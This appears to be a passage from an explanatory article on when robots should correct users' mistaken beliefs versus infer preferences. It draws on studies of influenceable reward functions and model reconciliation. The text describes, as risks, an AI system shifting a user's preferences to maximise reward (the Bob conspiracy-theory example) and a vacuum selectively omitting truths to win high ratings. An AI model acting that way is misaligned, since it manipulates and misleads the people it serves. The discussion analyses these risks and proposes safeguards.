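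People may also distrust a correction because it comes from a robot. In *Can You Handle The Truth* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 98 people solved a task with a robot that either corrected their false beliefs or followed their mistaken instructions. The two groups trusted the robot about equally and rated it as equally warm and competent, but some reluctance to trust its input remained. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot that considered people's desires and beliefs was more transparent and caused fewer misunderstandings. These results are compatible, because people can understand a robot better without trusting it more.

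A cautious user may also forbid the action that would show them they are wrong. The warehouse user expects falls, so they will never allow a crossing. A demonstration with lower stakes would avoid this problem. For example, the robot could carry an empty box, or someone could put a net below the edge. If this reduced the penalty for a fall from 100 points to $L$, the user would value the crossing at $4 - 0.2L$ and prefer it to the long path whenever $L$ is below 20. The user would still have to accept that the robot will cross just as safely with a real parcel and no net.

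### When a correction changes what people want

A system that can change people's beliefs may also be able to change their preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write a person's reward function as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The AI system's actions can change $\theta$. Correcting a false belief and manipulating someone both change $\theta$, so the mathematics alone doesn't show which changes are acceptable.

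In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one is worth +100. A system that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will therefore convert him if it has at least three chances to show him a theory, even though he would originally have objected.

Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would have a reason to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. They find that each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

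Requiring corrections to be true removes some of the danger. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planning program could invent explanations and deceive people. But a system can still steer people by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose the vacuum chooses its explanations to get high ratings. It could truthfully tell the owner that its wheels slip on hardwood, but leave out that a rubber mat would solve the problem. The owner would accept a dirty living room and rate the vacuum highly, without forming any new false beliefs.

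Model reconciliation carries a further risk if a system uses it during elicitation. The robot's model includes its goal, so the robot might "correct" the user by telling them what it is trying to achieve. This makes sense when the robot is explaining a plan. But when it is trying to learn the user's goal, the user is the authority, and the robot should not treat a difference between the two goals as the user's mistake.

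As a safeguard, the system could ask about outcomes both before and after it corrects the user. The warehouse robot could ask how bad a fall would be compared with a late parcel, explain that it doesn't fall, and ask again. The explanation gives the user no reason to mind a fall less, so a very different second answer would suggest that the explanation had changed more than the user's estimate of the risk.

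This check works less well if people don't yet know what they want. Someone who has never owned a robot vacuum may have no settled view on how much noise to accept for a cleaner floor. They need information to form a preference, and the information they get may influence that preference.

### Correcting, inferring or both

Correction is most useful when the user will give a lot more feedback. A two-minute explanation is worth more to someone who will compare 50 clips than to someone who wants one cup of tea. Correction also matters more when the user will act on the belief themselves, for example by driving a robot that can topple. The system should give the user a fact they can understand and, ideally, check.

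Inference is the only option for feedback that people have already given and can't revise. It is also safer than correction when the system's own model may be wrong. If a robot with a bad map convinces a user that an open corridor is blocked, the user's answers will agree with the robot's mistake, and the robot will lose its best chance of discovering it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the user dispute an explanation, which may lead the robot to update its own model.

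A system can also correct the user and then allow for the chance that the correction failed. Suppose the warehouse robot explains that it won't fall, and estimates that 80 per cent of users believe it and 20 per cent still expect it to fall. The user then chooses between the edge path and the long path.

| How the robot interprets the choice | If the user picks the edge path | If the user picks the long path |
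|---|---|---|
| It assumes the correction worked | 55 to 1 for speed | 55 to 1 for the shelves |
| It allows a 20% chance that it failed | 55 to 1 for speed | 4.6 to 1 for the shelves |

A user who still feared a fall would almost never pick the edge path, so that choice is as informative as before. Choosing the long path is now much weaker evidence. If the user picks it three times in a row, the odds rise only to 4.8 to 1, not to 160,000 to 1, and more such choices can never raise them above 5 to 1.

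If the user picks the long path, the robot can ask how likely they think a fall is. If they still answer 20 per cent, the robot shouldn't count the choice as evidence about the shelves. It can offer a safer demonstration, or ask about the middle path, where the fear of a fall makes no difference.
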